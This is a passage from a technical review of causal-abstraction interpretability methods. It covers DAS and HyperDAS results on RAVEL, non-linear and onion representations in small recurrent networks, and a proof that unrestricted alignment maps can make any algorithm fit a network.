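| City | 55.8 / 77.9 | 70.8 / 93.9 | 76.9 / 90.9 |
| Nobel laureate | 56.0 / 93.5 | 55.4 / 95.1 | 59.2 / 88.4 |
| Occupation | 50.7 / 88.1 | 50.4 / 99.1 | 47.1 / 89.1 |
| Physical object | 85.0 / 97.9 | 92.7 / 97.2 | 94.8 / 97.5 |
| Verb | 74.3 / 79.6 | 93.0 / 98.9 | 42.3 / 82.9 |
| Average disentangle score | 76.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |

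The asymmetric variant has the highest average, but its gains are uneven, at about 19 points for verbs, 15 for cities and only half a point for Nobel laureates. For laureates and occupations, its cause score is slightly below the MDAS baseline, so all of the improvement on these two comes from disturbing other attributes less often.

The symmetric variant's average understates its performance on cities and physical objects, where it beats the asymmetric variant. Most of the gap between their averages comes from verbs, where the symmetric variant's cause score is only 42.3.

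These results come from a separate hypernetwork for each type of entity. When Sun and colleagues trained one asymmetric model on all five types, they reported an average of 80.7, although the five scores they list average about 81.7. The symmetric model fell to 54.8. It did little better than a method that does nothing, since its iso scores were all above 94 but its cause scores ranged from 2.0 to 21.6.

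MDAS fixes both the token and the subspace of its intervention, so comparing it with HyperDAS changes two things at once. An ablation on cities helps separate their effects. Removing the attention modules that connect the hypernetwork to the target model reduced the disentangle score from 82.4 to 76.1. Without those modules, $e$ and $v$ can depend only on the concept's description, so every prompt about the same concept gets the same subspace, though the token scores can still use the hidden states. MDAS scored about 66.9 on cities, so more than half of HyperDAS's advantage there does not seem to depend on a subspace that changes with the prompt.

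Two other ablations are harder to interpret. Swapping whole hidden states instead of a subspace gave a cause score of 0.8. Replacing the transformer with a table that stores one vector for each concept gave a disentangle score of 31.0. In principle, the table should be able to match the version without cross-attention, which also provides one vector per concept, so the low score may reflect a failure of training.

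HyperDAS also takes more computation to train than MDAS, about 2.4 times as much for one epoch on the country attribute. It uses less memory if a researcher wants all 23 attributes at the same time. HyperDAS then needs 68 GB, including 16 GB for Llama, whereas 23 copies of MDAS need 110.3 GB. But training the MDAS subspaces one after another takes about 20 GB at a time. The 68 GB figure is also for a single model covering every type of entity, which scored lower than the separate models.

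### Shortcuts and safeguards

The hypernetwork receives the base prompt, so it can learn to pass the iso test without finding a subspace. Suppose the description specifies a city's latitude and the base input is "Vienna, known for its Imperial palaces, is a city in the country of". The correct answer after the swap is still "Austria". In early training runs, HyperDAS learned to compare the attribute in the description with the one the base prompt calls for, and to skip the intervention whenever they differed. This gives a perfect iso score even if the subspace for latitude also contains the country.

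Sun and colleagues blocked this by masking the base prompt from the point where it mentions the attribute, so HyperDAS can neither use the masked hidden states nor intervene on them. The mask works because Llama processes text from left to right, so the hidden states for "Vienna" contain nothing about the words that follow. It doesn't remove earlier clues. In "People in Paris speak", for example, "People in" might already suggest a question about language. The test prompts differ from the training prompts, which makes the exact wording harder to exploit, but similar clues could appear in both.

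The soft token weights provide another shortcut. During training, HyperDAS can insert a mixture of many source tokens, or copy one source token into many places in the base. Either gives it much more control over the output than a normal interchange intervention. A sparsity loss discourages the copying by penalising any source token whose weights add up to more than 1:

$$L_{\text{sparse}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \begin{cases} \sum_b G_{b,c} & \text{if } \sum_b G_{b,c} > 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

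$C$ is the number of source tokens. The weight on this loss starts at zero and rises during the second half of training.

At test time, HyperDAS replaces the soft weights with strict pairs. It keeps a pair only if that pair has the highest score for both of its tokens, and it leaves every other base token unchanged. Sun and colleagues compared three models on occupations, each trained with a different amount of sparsity loss. All three scored about 94 with soft weights. The model with no sparsity loss copied one source token into most of the base prompt, and the one with too much mixed all the hidden states together. Both failed with strict pairs. In the main results, which use strict pairs, no score for occupations is above 79.

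Strict pairing prevents mixtures but still lets HyperDAS use more than one pair. HyperDAS selected several tokens in 53% of cases, so it often had more places to intervene than MDAS did. Pairing also doesn't ensure that the chosen tokens normally hold the attribute. At layer 29, HyperDAS often intervened on punctuation in JSON prompts. The model may move information there, or the hypernetwork may just have found a convenient place from which to change the answer.

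The symmetric variant addresses a different problem, which is that asymmetric HyperDAS can read a variable at one token position and write it at another. If a variable has a location in the network, a researcher should be able to read and overwrite its value there. For city names with three tokens, asymmetric HyperDAS took the value from the last token in at least 95% of source prompts but usually inserted it at the second-last token of the base. Swapping an input with itself would then generally change the hidden state, which an interchange intervention should never do.

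To discourage this, Sun and colleagues randomly switched the order of the base and source states when they trained the token scores. The symmetric variant favoured the last token in both prompts. But symmetry constrains only the choice of tokens. The subspace can still depend on the particular pair, and a symmetric map can still push the model towards an answer through a mechanism the model itself never uses. The variant without this safeguard had the best average score.

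### Non-linear entries in the 2025 shared task

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, compares methods on a wider range of tasks. Its causal-variable track scores alignment maps by their IIA. The tasks include RAVEL's continent, country and language attributes, the carried digit in two-digit addition, and multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects. The multiple-choice task has one variable for the position of the correct answer and another for the answer token.

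Hirlimann, Liu and colleagues entered the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, a competition that used this benchmark. The organisers, Arad and colleagues, report significant gains from "low-dimensional and non-linear projections". Their results confirm a large gain on one task with one model. The scores below are for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Each is an average over layers and test sets, with the score for the best layer in brackets.

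| Variable | DAS | tanh only | Small network and tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Country | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Position of the correct answer | 77 (91) | not entered | 81 (94) |
| Answer token | 94 (100) | not entered | 95 (100) |
| Carried digit | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | not entered |

The entries improved on DAS by 8 to 12 points for the RAVEL attributes and by 1 to 4 points for multiple choice, but did not improve on it for arithmetic. On Qwen 2.5, a model with half a billion parameters, multiple-choice scores rose by at most 4 points. The private test set for multiple choice has only 50 examples, so small gains there are weak evidence. The team submitted no entries for Gemma 2, the other model in these comparisons.

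The RAVEL gains probably do not come from non-linear structure in Llama. The small network can represent far more complicated relationships than tanh alone, yet the two methods did equally well. The non-linear steps may only have helped training find a better rotation. If so, the result shows that the DAS baseline could have been better, but it is little evidence about whether the variables lie on curves.

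Intervention size is another possible explanation, because it strongly affects the balance between cause and iso. The organisers call the successful projections low-dimensional but don't give their dimensions. The proceedings, *The 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (2025), contain papers on three entries in the other track, on circuits, but none by Hirlimann's team. A plain rotation with the same intervention size and training schedule would be a useful control.

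MIB's scores are not comparable with those of HyperDAS. MIB uses a later version of Llama and only three of RAVEL's city attributes, and its main scores are averages over layers, whereas HyperDAS reports the score for its best layer.

### Hypernetworks after HyperDAS

Later work has used hypernetworks mainly for steering, which means changing a model's activations to make it behave in a desired way. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the HyperDAS architecture for this purpose. Its hypernetwork takes an instruction such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax" and produces a vector to add to the model's hidden states. The hypernetwork is trained to make the desired text more likely, without a source input or a swap.

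The hypernetwork was trained on about 16,000 steering instructions from the AxBench benchmark. A language model graded the outputs from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the original prompt and on following the steering instruction, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three grades. On Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, the best version scored 0.608 on instructions absent from its training data. ReFT-r1, the strongest earlier steering method in the comparison, scored 0.509 even though its training data included the instructions it was tested on. Putting the instruction in the prompt scored 0.762.

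HyperSteer performed much better with access to the model's activations. A version that used only the steering instruction scored 0.373 on new instructions. Starting from a trained language model also helped HyperSteer but made no noticeable difference to HyperDAS.

*HyperTransport* (2026) applies a similar idea to image generators. A small hypernetwork takes an encoding of a concept and outputs the weights and biases of an intervention. On 167 concepts outside its training set, it roughly matched LinEAS, a method that fits each intervention separately, and needed only one pass through the hypernetwork per concept. As in HyperDAS, the intervention is simple and the network that determines it is non-linear. A more elaborate hypernetwork brought no meaningful improvement with 32 sentences per concept.

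*Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) makes the intervention itself non-linear. It moves each hidden state along a path defined by a differential equation:

$$h' = h + \int_0^T v_\theta(\varphi_t(h), t, c)\,dt$$

Here $\varphi_t(h)$ is the state at time $t$, and $c$ is a description of the desired concept. The velocity $v_\theta$ is a learned network, so its direction can change along the way and differ between tokens. A fixed steering vector is the special case of constant velocity.

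A hypernetwork can succeed at steering by creating new behaviour, whether or not the model already represented the concept in the way the intervention assumes. In DAS, the same outcome would be a false positive, so good steering results are not evidence that hypernetworks can find a model's own variables.

### When the map trains on the score

All of these DAS variants, like plain DAS, train on the outcome the benchmark measures. Testing on new examples protects against memorising the training pairs only if the new examples differ from those pairs in relevant ways.

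The HyperDAS experiments test on new prompts about entities that also appear in training. The training data include every entity from RAVEL's five types, including 3,552 cities and 928 Nobel laureates, so the hypernetwork could have learned something specific about Paris or Marie Curie. RAVEL provides a split with new entities that would test this. In the original RAVEL experiments, MDAS scored 5.5 points lower on that split than on new wording, so the choice of split can matter even for a linear map.

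Testing on new entities would still not show whether a successful swap is due to the map or the model. Suppose a layer stores only which of four cities the prompt mentions, and the model computes the country later. A flexible map could relabel the states for Paris, Lyon, Vienna and Graz as (France, 1), (France, 2), (Austria, 1) and (Austria, 2). If we replace Lyon's country coordinate with Vienna's, we get (Austria, 2), the state for Graz. The rest of the model then outputs "Austria". Every swap like this succeeds, even though the grouping by country comes from the map.

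RAVEL's iso score offers some protection. If we ask for the latitude after this swap, the model gives Graz's instead of Lyon's, so the swap fails the test. But a more flexible map might find an unusual hidden state that makes the model answer "Austria" when asked for the country and still give Lyon's latitude. The iso score also covers only the attributes in the benchmark, so it can't detect damage to anything else the model knows about the city.

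Flexible maps have produced false positives in practice. Sutter and colleagues obtained high scores with non-linear maps even on language models with random weights.

One way to reduce the problem is to learn the coordinates without using the score. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) does this with a method called MFA, which divides activation space into regions and gives each region its own local directions. MFA learns the regions and directions from the activations alone. A second step then uses the benchmark's training data to select which components represent the variable. On MIB's multiple-choice and RAVEL tasks, MFA consistently beat other unsupervised methods and was often competitive with supervised ones. The map can follow curved structure, but the training signal has far less influence on its shape than in DAS. The selection step can still pick components that happen to produce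 the right output.

An average score can also obscure which inputs a hypothesis explains well. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) use the results of swaps between pairs of inputs to divide the inputs into a group the hypothesis explains well and a group it doesn't. They then look for what distinguishes the groups and use that to improve the hypothesis. On a small logic task, repeating this procedure recovered a full algorithm from scratch. The same approach could help with RAVEL, where HyperDAS's cause score of 55.4 for Nobel laureates might mean that it transfers some attributes reliably and others hardly at all, or that it succeeds about half the time on each.

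## Controlled experiments on small trained networks

Nobody knows exactly how Llama stores a city's country, so a benchmark on Llama can't show whether a flexible map found a variable or created it. Small networks are easier to check because researchers can inspect every neuron, train many copies and choose which algorithm a network will use. The strongest case for non-linear maps and some of the clearest evidence against trusting them both come from such networks.

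### Sequences that linear maps miss

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues present the case in favour. They trained GRUs, a type of recurrent network, to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens from a set of 30. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a single hidden state, so after the last token this state has to hold the whole sequence. The network then repeats the sequence, receiving each token it produces as its next input. The networks had between 48 and 1,024 neurons, and even the smallest repeated 95% of new sequences without a mistake.

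The first hypothesis was that each position in the sequence has its own linear subspace. The researchers tested this with a version of DAS that learns both the rotation and which rotated coordinates belong to which position. For example, if the base is "xdyc" and the source is "bkam", replacing the base's values in the subspaces for the first and third positions with the source's should make the network output "bdac". A swap counts as a success only if the whole output sequence is right, so chance accuracy is close to zero.

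The second hypothesis was that the network stores pairs of neighbouring tokens, such as "bd", "da" and "ac". This would suit a network that receives its own last output, because after producing "d" it could find the pair that begins with "d".

The table shows how often each type of intervention produced the right sequence, averaged over five networks of each size. The last column is for a third, non-linear hypothesis.

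| Neurons | Subspace for each token | Subspace for each pair | Tokens at different scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Both linear hypotheses fit the largest networks and fail on the two smallest sizes. Csordás and colleagues found the third hypothesis by looking at the GRU's update gates, which control how much of each new input enters the hidden state:

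$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t$$

Here $z_t$ is the gate and $u_t$ is the new content. In a network with 1,024 neurons, different groups of gates closed sharply at different times, which gave each position its own neurons. In a network with 64 neurons, all the gates closed gradually together, so each token entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. The researchers call this an onion representation, because the network reads the sequence by peeling off one layer at a time.

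One neuron is enough to show how this works. Suppose there are two symbols, + and −, which the network stores as 1 and −1, and each position has 0.4 times the scale of the previous one. The sequence "+ − +" becomes

$$1 - 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.76$$

The state is positive, so the first symbol is +. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.24, so the second symbol is −. Adding 0.4 leaves 0.16, so the third is +. This always works because the later symbols together can't outweigh an earlier one. To change the second symbol to +, we add 0.8 and get 1.56, which decodes as "+ + +". All three symbols share one direction, so a linear swap can only copy the whole state or nothing, and it can't make this change by moving the second symbol alone.

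The intervention for the real networks follows the same idea. To replace the token at position $j$, it adds

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g \odot \gamma^{j} + \beta j + b$$

Each token has a learned vector $e$, and $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ are learned vectors that set the scale for each neuron. With 64 neurons, this succeeded 87% of the time. When the researchers fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, so the scale could no longer shrink exponentially, it succeeded 21% of the time.

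### How far the onion result goes

To check whether DAS trains badly on small networks, Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs that don't receive their own outputs while repeating the sequence and so can't peel off layers. When these networks had 64 neurons, the search for pairs succeeded 95% of the time, so DAS can find linear subspaces at this size when they exist.

With 64 neurons, the onion intervention has 2,176 parameters, while DAS has 2,016 for the rotation alone and more for learning which coordinates to assign, so extra parameters don't explain the onion intervention's better results either. The onion intervention does use information that DAS lacks, because the researcher specifies which token is being replaced, while DAS uses only the two hidden states. This advantage is probably small, since a probe that peels off the layers could read 97% of the sequences from the hidden state.

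Other probes did much worse on the same networks. A linear probe recovered 1% of sequences, and an ordinary non-linear probe, which predicts the whole sequence at once, recovered 4%, so non-linearity was not enough without the right procedure. Csordás and colleagues did not train an invertible network as an alignment map, so their result doesn't show that a RevNet would find the onion representation. Their intervention worked because they had guessed its form from the gates.

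A high score from this intervention is, by itself, weak evidence for an onion. The intervention succeeded 94% of the time in networks with 1,024 neurons, although DAS found a separate subspace for each position. It even reached 98% on networks of this size that never receive their own outputs. The researchers suggest that giving each neuron its own decay rate lets the intervention imitate gates that close one after another. The evidence for the small networks is stronger because the linear methods failed there, the gates closed gradually, and only peeling could decode the state.

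*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* lists the onion as a counterexample to the strong form of the hypothesis. The counterexample is narrow because an onion gives access to tokens only in sequence, which suits repetition better than tasks that need to look up items in any order. Csordás and colleagues point out that large language models also have to fit many features into a limited space, which might favour similar codes, but they did not test this.

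In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) later studied a more natural task, in which an LSTM, another type of recurrent network, repeats English words one speech sound at a time. They measured each sound's contribution as the change in the hidden state when the network reads it. The contributions shrank with position, as the onion hypothesis predicts, but their direction also changed, so the same sound had less similar contributions at positions further apart.

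The researchers therefore let the intervention rotate as well as shrink:

$$s_p^{\text{spiral}} = R(p)\,s_p$$

$R(p)$ rotates pairs of coordinates by angles proportional to the position $p$. This "spiral" intervention beat both the onion and a linear baseline based on DAS. Its formula for position has seven-eighths as many parameters as the onion's, so a larger parameter count doesn't explain the better result. Interventions failed more often when the new sequence broke the sound patterns of English, which suggests that the code depends on the words the network has learned and may not support every combination.

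### The hierarchical equality task

The onion intervention had a specific form that the researchers could compare with the network's gates. A RevNet is a general-purpose map, so its success is harder to interpret. Sutter and colleagues tested one on the task that Geiger and colleagues had used to introduce DAS. The input consists of four objects, each a vector of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, and the correct output is

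$$(x_1 == x_2) == (x_3 == x_4)$$

The network was again a small MLP with three layers of 16 neurons, and it solved the task almost perfectly. Sutter and colleagues compared three algorithms that also solve it:

- "Both equality relations" works out whether $x_1 == x_2$ and whether $x_3 == x_4$, then compares the results.
- "Left equality relation" has only $x_1 == x_2$ as an inner variable and does the rest in one step.
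- "Identity of first argument" copies $x_1$ into an inner variable and leaves all the work to the final step.

The experiments tested each algorithm with three alignment maps. The first is the identity map, which leaves the neurons as they are, and a greedy search picks which neurons to assign to each variable. The second is an orthogonal matrix, as in ordinary DAS. The third is the 10-layer RevNet described earlier. Each experiment was repeated with 10 random seeds and measured IIA on 10,000 new interventions, where chance is about 0.5.

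The identity map generally did worst. With the orthogonal map, IIA for both equality-based algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, while with the RevNet it was nearly perfect in every layer. In the original experiment by Geiger and colleagues, the decline came earlier. With an intervention size of 8, their IIA for both equalities was 0.57 in the second layer. For the left equality alone, it was 0.90, 0.56 and 0.50 in the three layers.

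Even the high linear score in the first layer is weak evidence that the network has computed equality there, because the same swap would work on the raw input. We can rotate $x_1$ and $x_2$ into coordinates for their difference and their sum. If we then replace the base's difference with the source's, the base pair becomes equal exactly when the source pair is equal.

Geiger and colleagues searched the left-equality subspace for a part that encodes $x_1$, to try to rule out a simpler explanation. This gave an IIA of only 0.51, and they concluded that the network represents an abstract relation between the objects. But a subspace that encodes the difference $x_1 - x_2$ would also fail this test, since $x_1$ can't be recovered from the difference alone.

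### Two readings of the third layer

The RevNet may succeed in the third layer because the hidden states still contain the two equalities in a non-linear form. As described earlier, states that disagree on at least one equality are much further apart than the closest states that agree on both, and a flexible map could use this difference to separate them.

The other reading is that the map computes the equalities from leftover information that the network no longer uses. Suppose the third layer has two neurons. The first is 1 if the final answer is true and −1 if it is false. The second is 1 if the left pair is equal and −1 if it isn't, but the rest of the network ignores it. A map can use these to work out whether the right pair is equal:

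$$\varphi(h_1, h_2) = (h_2,\ h_1 h_2)$$

The first new coordinate is the left equality and the second is the right equality. This map is invertible as long as $h_2$ isn't zero.

Suppose both pairs are equal in the base and both are unequal in the source. The correct answer is "true" in each case, so the hidden states are (1, 1) and (1, −1). If we replace the base's left equality with the source's, the algorithm's answer becomes "false", because one pair is now equal and the other isn't. The map's coordinates change from (1, 1) to (−1, 1), and its inverse turns these into the hidden state (−1, −1). The network then outputs "false", as predicted. The swap succeeds because the map compares the two equalities when it converts the coordinates back, even though the network never compares them after this layer.

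A rotation can't do this because the two hidden states differ only in the neuron that the network ignores, and a linear swap can lower the first neuron to 0 but no further. As in the experiment, a rotation fails in this simple example and a non-linear map succeeds.

The structure of the MLP favours the second reading for the third layer. Only a matrix multiplication and a softmax follow that layer, and these can't compare two equalities. If we plot the four combinations of equal and unequal pairs as the corners of a square, the two "true" cases are at opposite corners, and no straight line separates them from the "false" cases. Any third-layer state that produces the right answer must therefore already contain the result of the comparison.

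The distances between hidden states fit this explanation. In the first layer, Sutter and colleagues found that the closest states with different answers were about 0.024 apart, roughly twice the distance between the closest states that differed in at least one equality. In the third layer, the two distances were 0.089 and 0.015, a ratio of almost six. These are averages over 10 seeds and vary a lot, but they suggest that the network groups states by answer more strongly in the third layer than in the first.

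The orthogonal map's failure in the third layer was therefore informative, and the RevNet's success hid it. The same argument is inconclusive for the second layer, because another non-linear step follows it. The network could still make the comparison in that step, and the second layer might encode the equalities in a form that a rotation can't isolate.

### The algorithm the RevNet could not fit

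For "identity of first argument", IIA stayed near 0.5 with all three maps, including the RevNet. This may be because the network discards the identity of $x_1$, in which case no map could recover it.

The earlier finding that no two sampled inputs shared a hidden state is evidence against this. Sutter and colleagues checked 1,280,000 inputs and repeated the test with 10 random seeds.

A lack of capacity would explain why the RevNet could fit 1,000 interventions but not 1,280,000. Both scores are on training data, so poor generalisation to new inputs can't explain the failure. If each of its inner networks has a single hidden layer, the RevNet has about 5,000 weights, which may be enough to memorise 1,000 yes-or-no outcomes but not 1,280,000. To fit the larger set, it would need a general rule for reading and rewriting $x_1$.

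Such a rule is hard to learn because the network pushes together inputs that agree on both equalities. The first layer shrinks the distance between the closest such inputs from about 0.085 to 0.0006, a factor of about 150. It shrinks the distance between the closest inputs that disagree on an equality by a factor of only about 15.

Results from earlier in training are consistent with this. Some RevNets partly fitted this algorithm during the first half of a short training run, especially in the third layer, but the fit weakened in the second half. We would expect this if training gradually removes differences that don't affect the answer.

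Limited capacity is still an inferred explanation, because poor optimisation could also keep a RevNet from fitting the data. Training much larger RevNets on all 1,280,000 interventions and checking whether the training score rises would test it directly.

The failure also means that a RevNet of a fixed size can still distinguish some hypotheses, since it fitted variables that affect the answer and failed on one that the network had nearly erased. But this result depends on the size of the map as well as on the network, so a low score can't rule out an algorithm without some idea of what the map can fit.

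### The distributive-law task

For the equality task, nobody had fixed in advance which algorithm the network should use. Sutter and colleagues created a second task in which they could do so. It has six objects, which form three pairs. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ stand for whether the first, second and third pairs are equal. The correct output is

$$(a \wedge b) \vee (b \wedge c) = b \wedge (a \vee c)$$

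where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The two sides are equal by the distributive law, and each one suggests an algorithm. "And-Or-And" has the inner variables $a \wedge b$ and $b \wedge c$, and its last step is "or". "And-Or" has the inner variables $b$ and $a \vee c$, and its last step is "and".

The algorithms always agree on ordinary inputs but respond differently to swaps. Suppose all three pairs are unequal in the base, while the first two pairs are equal in the source. In And-Or-And, giving the base the source's value of $a \wedge b$ changes the answer to "true". In And-Or, the answer changes to "true" only if the base gets the source's values of both $b$ and $a \vee c$.

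Sutter and colleagues first trained MLPs with three hidden layers of 24 neurons in the usual way. The results didn't settle which algorithm these networks used. With orthogonal maps, And-Or scored higher than And-Or-And, especially in later layers, where And-Or-And fell towards 0.5. With small one-layer RevNets as the maps, the ranking in the second layer changed. And-Or-And scored almost perfectly with a hidden size of only 4, while And-Or never reached a perfect score there at any size tested.

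The researchers hypothesize that the network first learns And-Or-And in a simple form and later makes its encoding non-linear. Someone who trusted only the orthogonal maps could just as reasonably conclude that the network uses And-Or. With the 10-layer RevNet, both algorithms scored almost perfectly everywhere, so those results don't help to choose between them.

### Networks with a known algorithm

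Sutter and colleagues trained new networks to use one algorithm or the other, so that they would know which one each network used. The method reverses DAS by keeping the alignment map fixed and training the network until swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts. They assigned 12 of the 24 neurons in the second layer to each inner variable. A quarter of the training examples had no swap, and the rest were split equally among swaps of the first variable, the second, and both. All the networks solved the task with more than 99.9% accuracy.

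They then froze each network and tested both algorithms with new alignment maps. These are the results for the second layer:

| Algorithm the network learned | Alignment map | IIA for that algorithm | IIA for the other algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | Orthogonal | about 1.00 | about 0.75 |
| And-Or-And | 10-layer RevNet | nearly perfect | nearly perfect |
| And-Or | Orthogonal | about 1.00 | about 0.65 |
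| And-Or | 10-layer RevNet | perfect | perfect |

The identity map also favoured the correct algorithm. Doing nothing would score about 0.5 on this task, because the researchers chose the swaps so that half should change the output. The wrong algorithm therefore scored above chance even with an orthogonal map, but it was easy to distinguish from the correct one. With the RevNet, the two algorithms scored almost the same.

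In the And-Or-And networks, the RevNet must have used information that the trained-in algorithm doesn't need. Consider two bases in which the second pair is unequal, so $b$ is false. The first pair is equal in one base, and no pair is equal in the other. Both inner variables of And-Or-And are false in both bases, so that algorithm treats them identically. But if we set $b$ to true, And-Or predicts "true" for the first base and "false" for the second. A map can get both right only by detecting some other difference between the hidden states and turning it into a difference that affects the output.

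The RevNet result that both algorithms fit could be correct, because a network may have more than one correct description. Sutter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that several algorithms can align with the same network, and the definition of causal abstraction allows this. But a perfect score is then much less useful, because researchers usually want to know which intermediate results a network relies on. In these experiments, they couldn't determine this from the RevNet's score, even though the answer was already known.

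### Limits of the two tasks

The trained-in algorithms gave linear maps an advantage because the researchers assigned each variable to its own group of neurons, which made the correct answer linear. The experiment shows that orthogonal maps can identify an algorithm stored this way, but not that they would identify one stored along a curve or in an onion representation. In the small GRUs, the linear methods scored close to zero on networks that clearly stored the sequence.

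The RevNet was also very large relative to the networks it was used to explain. In the equality task, a RevNet with 5,000 weights is more than six times as large as the MLP, which has about 800. A map used on a language model is usually far smaller than the model, so it may be less able to implement an algorithm that the model doesn't. However, a language model's hidden states also contain more information for the map to use.

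Both tasks have only two possible outputs, so a map can succeed by pushing the hidden state to the correct side of a single boundary. This is much easier than producing a sequence of tokens correctly. A perfect score on the equality task is therefore weaker evidence than a similar score on the repetition task.

A useful next experiment would be to train a network to implement a known algorithm and encode the algorithm's variables non-linearly. Orthogonal maps should miss the algorithm, and we could test whether any RevNet is flexible enough to find it while still giving alternative algorithms a lower score.

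## The proof that an unrestricted map fits any algorithm

Two rival algorithms fitted the same small network when the alignment map was a 10-layer RevNet. Sutter and colleagues proved that an unrestricted map can always produce this result if the network solves the task and meets four other conditions. For every algorithm that solves the same task, there is then a set of bijections, one for each layer, under which every interchange intervention gives the output the algorithm predicts, so IIA is exactly 100% however the network actually works. For a network that adds three numbers, one map would support the hypothesis that it computes a + b first, and another would support b + c equally well.

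The theorem covers interventions that insert values from runs on real inputs, including runs that already contain interventions. DAS uses interventions of this kind. Stricter versions of causal abstraction also let the researcher insert arbitrary values, and the theorem does not extend to those versions.

### What the theorem assumes

The inputs must be countable, meaning that they can be put in a numbered list, even if the list never ends. Text inputs are countable because there are only finitely many token sequences of each length, and digital images are countable too. The equality task's inputs are real numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, which are not countable, although a computer can represent only finitely many of them.

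The proof requires the function from inputs to hidden states to be injective at every layer, meaning that no two inputs share a hidden state. If two inputs did share one, no map could separate them from that layer on. A single layer can easily merge states, since the activation function ReLU, for example, turns every negative number into zero. Whole networks seem to merge them rarely, and there are proofs of this for transformers.

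Every output must be reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, there must be some hidden state from which the rest of the network makes that answer strictly more probable than any other, though no real input has to produce that state. A language model can violate this condition if its hidden state is much smaller than its vocabulary, because some tokens may then never be the most probable. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) supports this theoretically by proving that, for all weights except a set with zero volume, common building blocks can produce almost any output vector. The condition is also easier to meet when the task has few answers, as in the Pythia experiments, where only the two people's names count.

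The proof requires a network with enough layers and enough neurons in each. Each variable of the algorithm needs its own coordinate, in a later layer than the variables it depends on, and each layer needs at least one spare coordinate. A chain of five inner variables therefore does not fit a network with three hidden layers, but large language models are big enough for most hypotheses. Because the proof uses only one coordinate per variable, keeping the intervention size small does not prevent a false fit.

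Finally, the network must solve the task on every input, since otherwise its output would sometimes differ from the algorithm's even without an intervention. Few networks are that accurate, but a researcher can discard the inputs that the network gets wrong, as RAVEL's tests generally do, and apply the theorem to the rest.

### A lookup table for XOR

The proof builds a lookup table, as an example with four inputs shows. The task is to compute x₁ XOR x₂, which is 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1. The algorithm copies x₁ into an inner variable V and then outputs V XOR x₂.

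Suppose the layer we examine has two neurons. The first already holds the answer, as 1 or −1, and the network outputs 1 whenever this neuron is positive. The second is left over from earlier layers and doesn't affect the output. The network makes no use of x₁ from this layer on, so the hypothesis is wrong here.

We now give each input its own number and put that number on both new coordinates.

| Input | Hidden state | New coordinates |
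|---|---|---|
| 00 | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 01 | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| 10 | (1, 2) | (3, 3) |
| 11 | (−1, 2) | (4, 4) |

If we assign the first coordinate to V, a swap takes the first coordinate from the source and keeps the second from the base. Four of the 16 possible combinations come from swapping an input with itself. The other 12, such as (3, 1), never occur on a real input. Each combination identifies both the source and the base, so we can work out which output the algorithm predicts for it.

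| | Source 00 | Source 01 | Source 10 | Source 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 00 | natural | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base 01 | 1 | natural | 0 | 0 |
| Base 10 | 0 | 0 | natural | 1 |
| Base 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | natural |

Six of the 12 combinations should produce an output of 1, and the other six should produce 0. The hidden states (1, 3), (1, 4), …, (1, 8) never occur on real inputs, but the network outputs 1 from each of them. We let the inverse map send the first six combinations to these states and the other six to (−1, 3), (−1, 4), …, (−1, 8), from which the network outputs 0.

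For example, if the base is 00 and the source is 10, the swap gives (3, 1). The inverse map turns this into (1, 3), and the network outputs 1, which matches the algorithm's output. All 16 swaps succeed, so IIA is 100%. We can complete the bijection by matching the remaining hidden states with the remaining coordinates in any one-to-one way, because no swap uses them.

This construction uses only the list of 12 outputs from the algorithm. There are 2¹² = 4,096 possible lists, and the same network fits all of them. If the inner variable were a copy of x₂ instead, we would only need to change some of the entries.

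A linear map cannot store this table. In a linear swap, the change from putting 11 into 00 is the opposite of the change from putting 00 into 11. The algorithm predicts 1 for both swaps, and the first neuron starts at −1 in both. If one swap raises it above zero, the other must lower it further. This rules out every invertible linear map, including every rotation. Linear maps can still fit features that have no effect on the output, like the inert gender neuron in *Parasite Features*.

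### Recoding a circuit

A map that follows a simple rule can also make a wrong hypothesis fit. The earlier map, for example, computed the right equality from the left equality and the final answer. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) applies the same recoding to a circuit that takes four bits and compares two pairs. Because the recoding is a bijection, the descriptions before and after it are equally exact under the theory of causal abstraction.

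Geiger and colleagues relate such problems to an older debate in philosophy about what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. Early accounts required only a mapping under which the system's states change in step with the computation's. Because of "triviality arguments", many philosophers came to believe that this condition was too easy to meet. David Chalmers responded by requiring the system to divide into parts whose causal relations match those of the computation. Interchange interventions test these causal relations, but the XOR example passes the test because we were free to choose the parts.

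### From four inputs to any task

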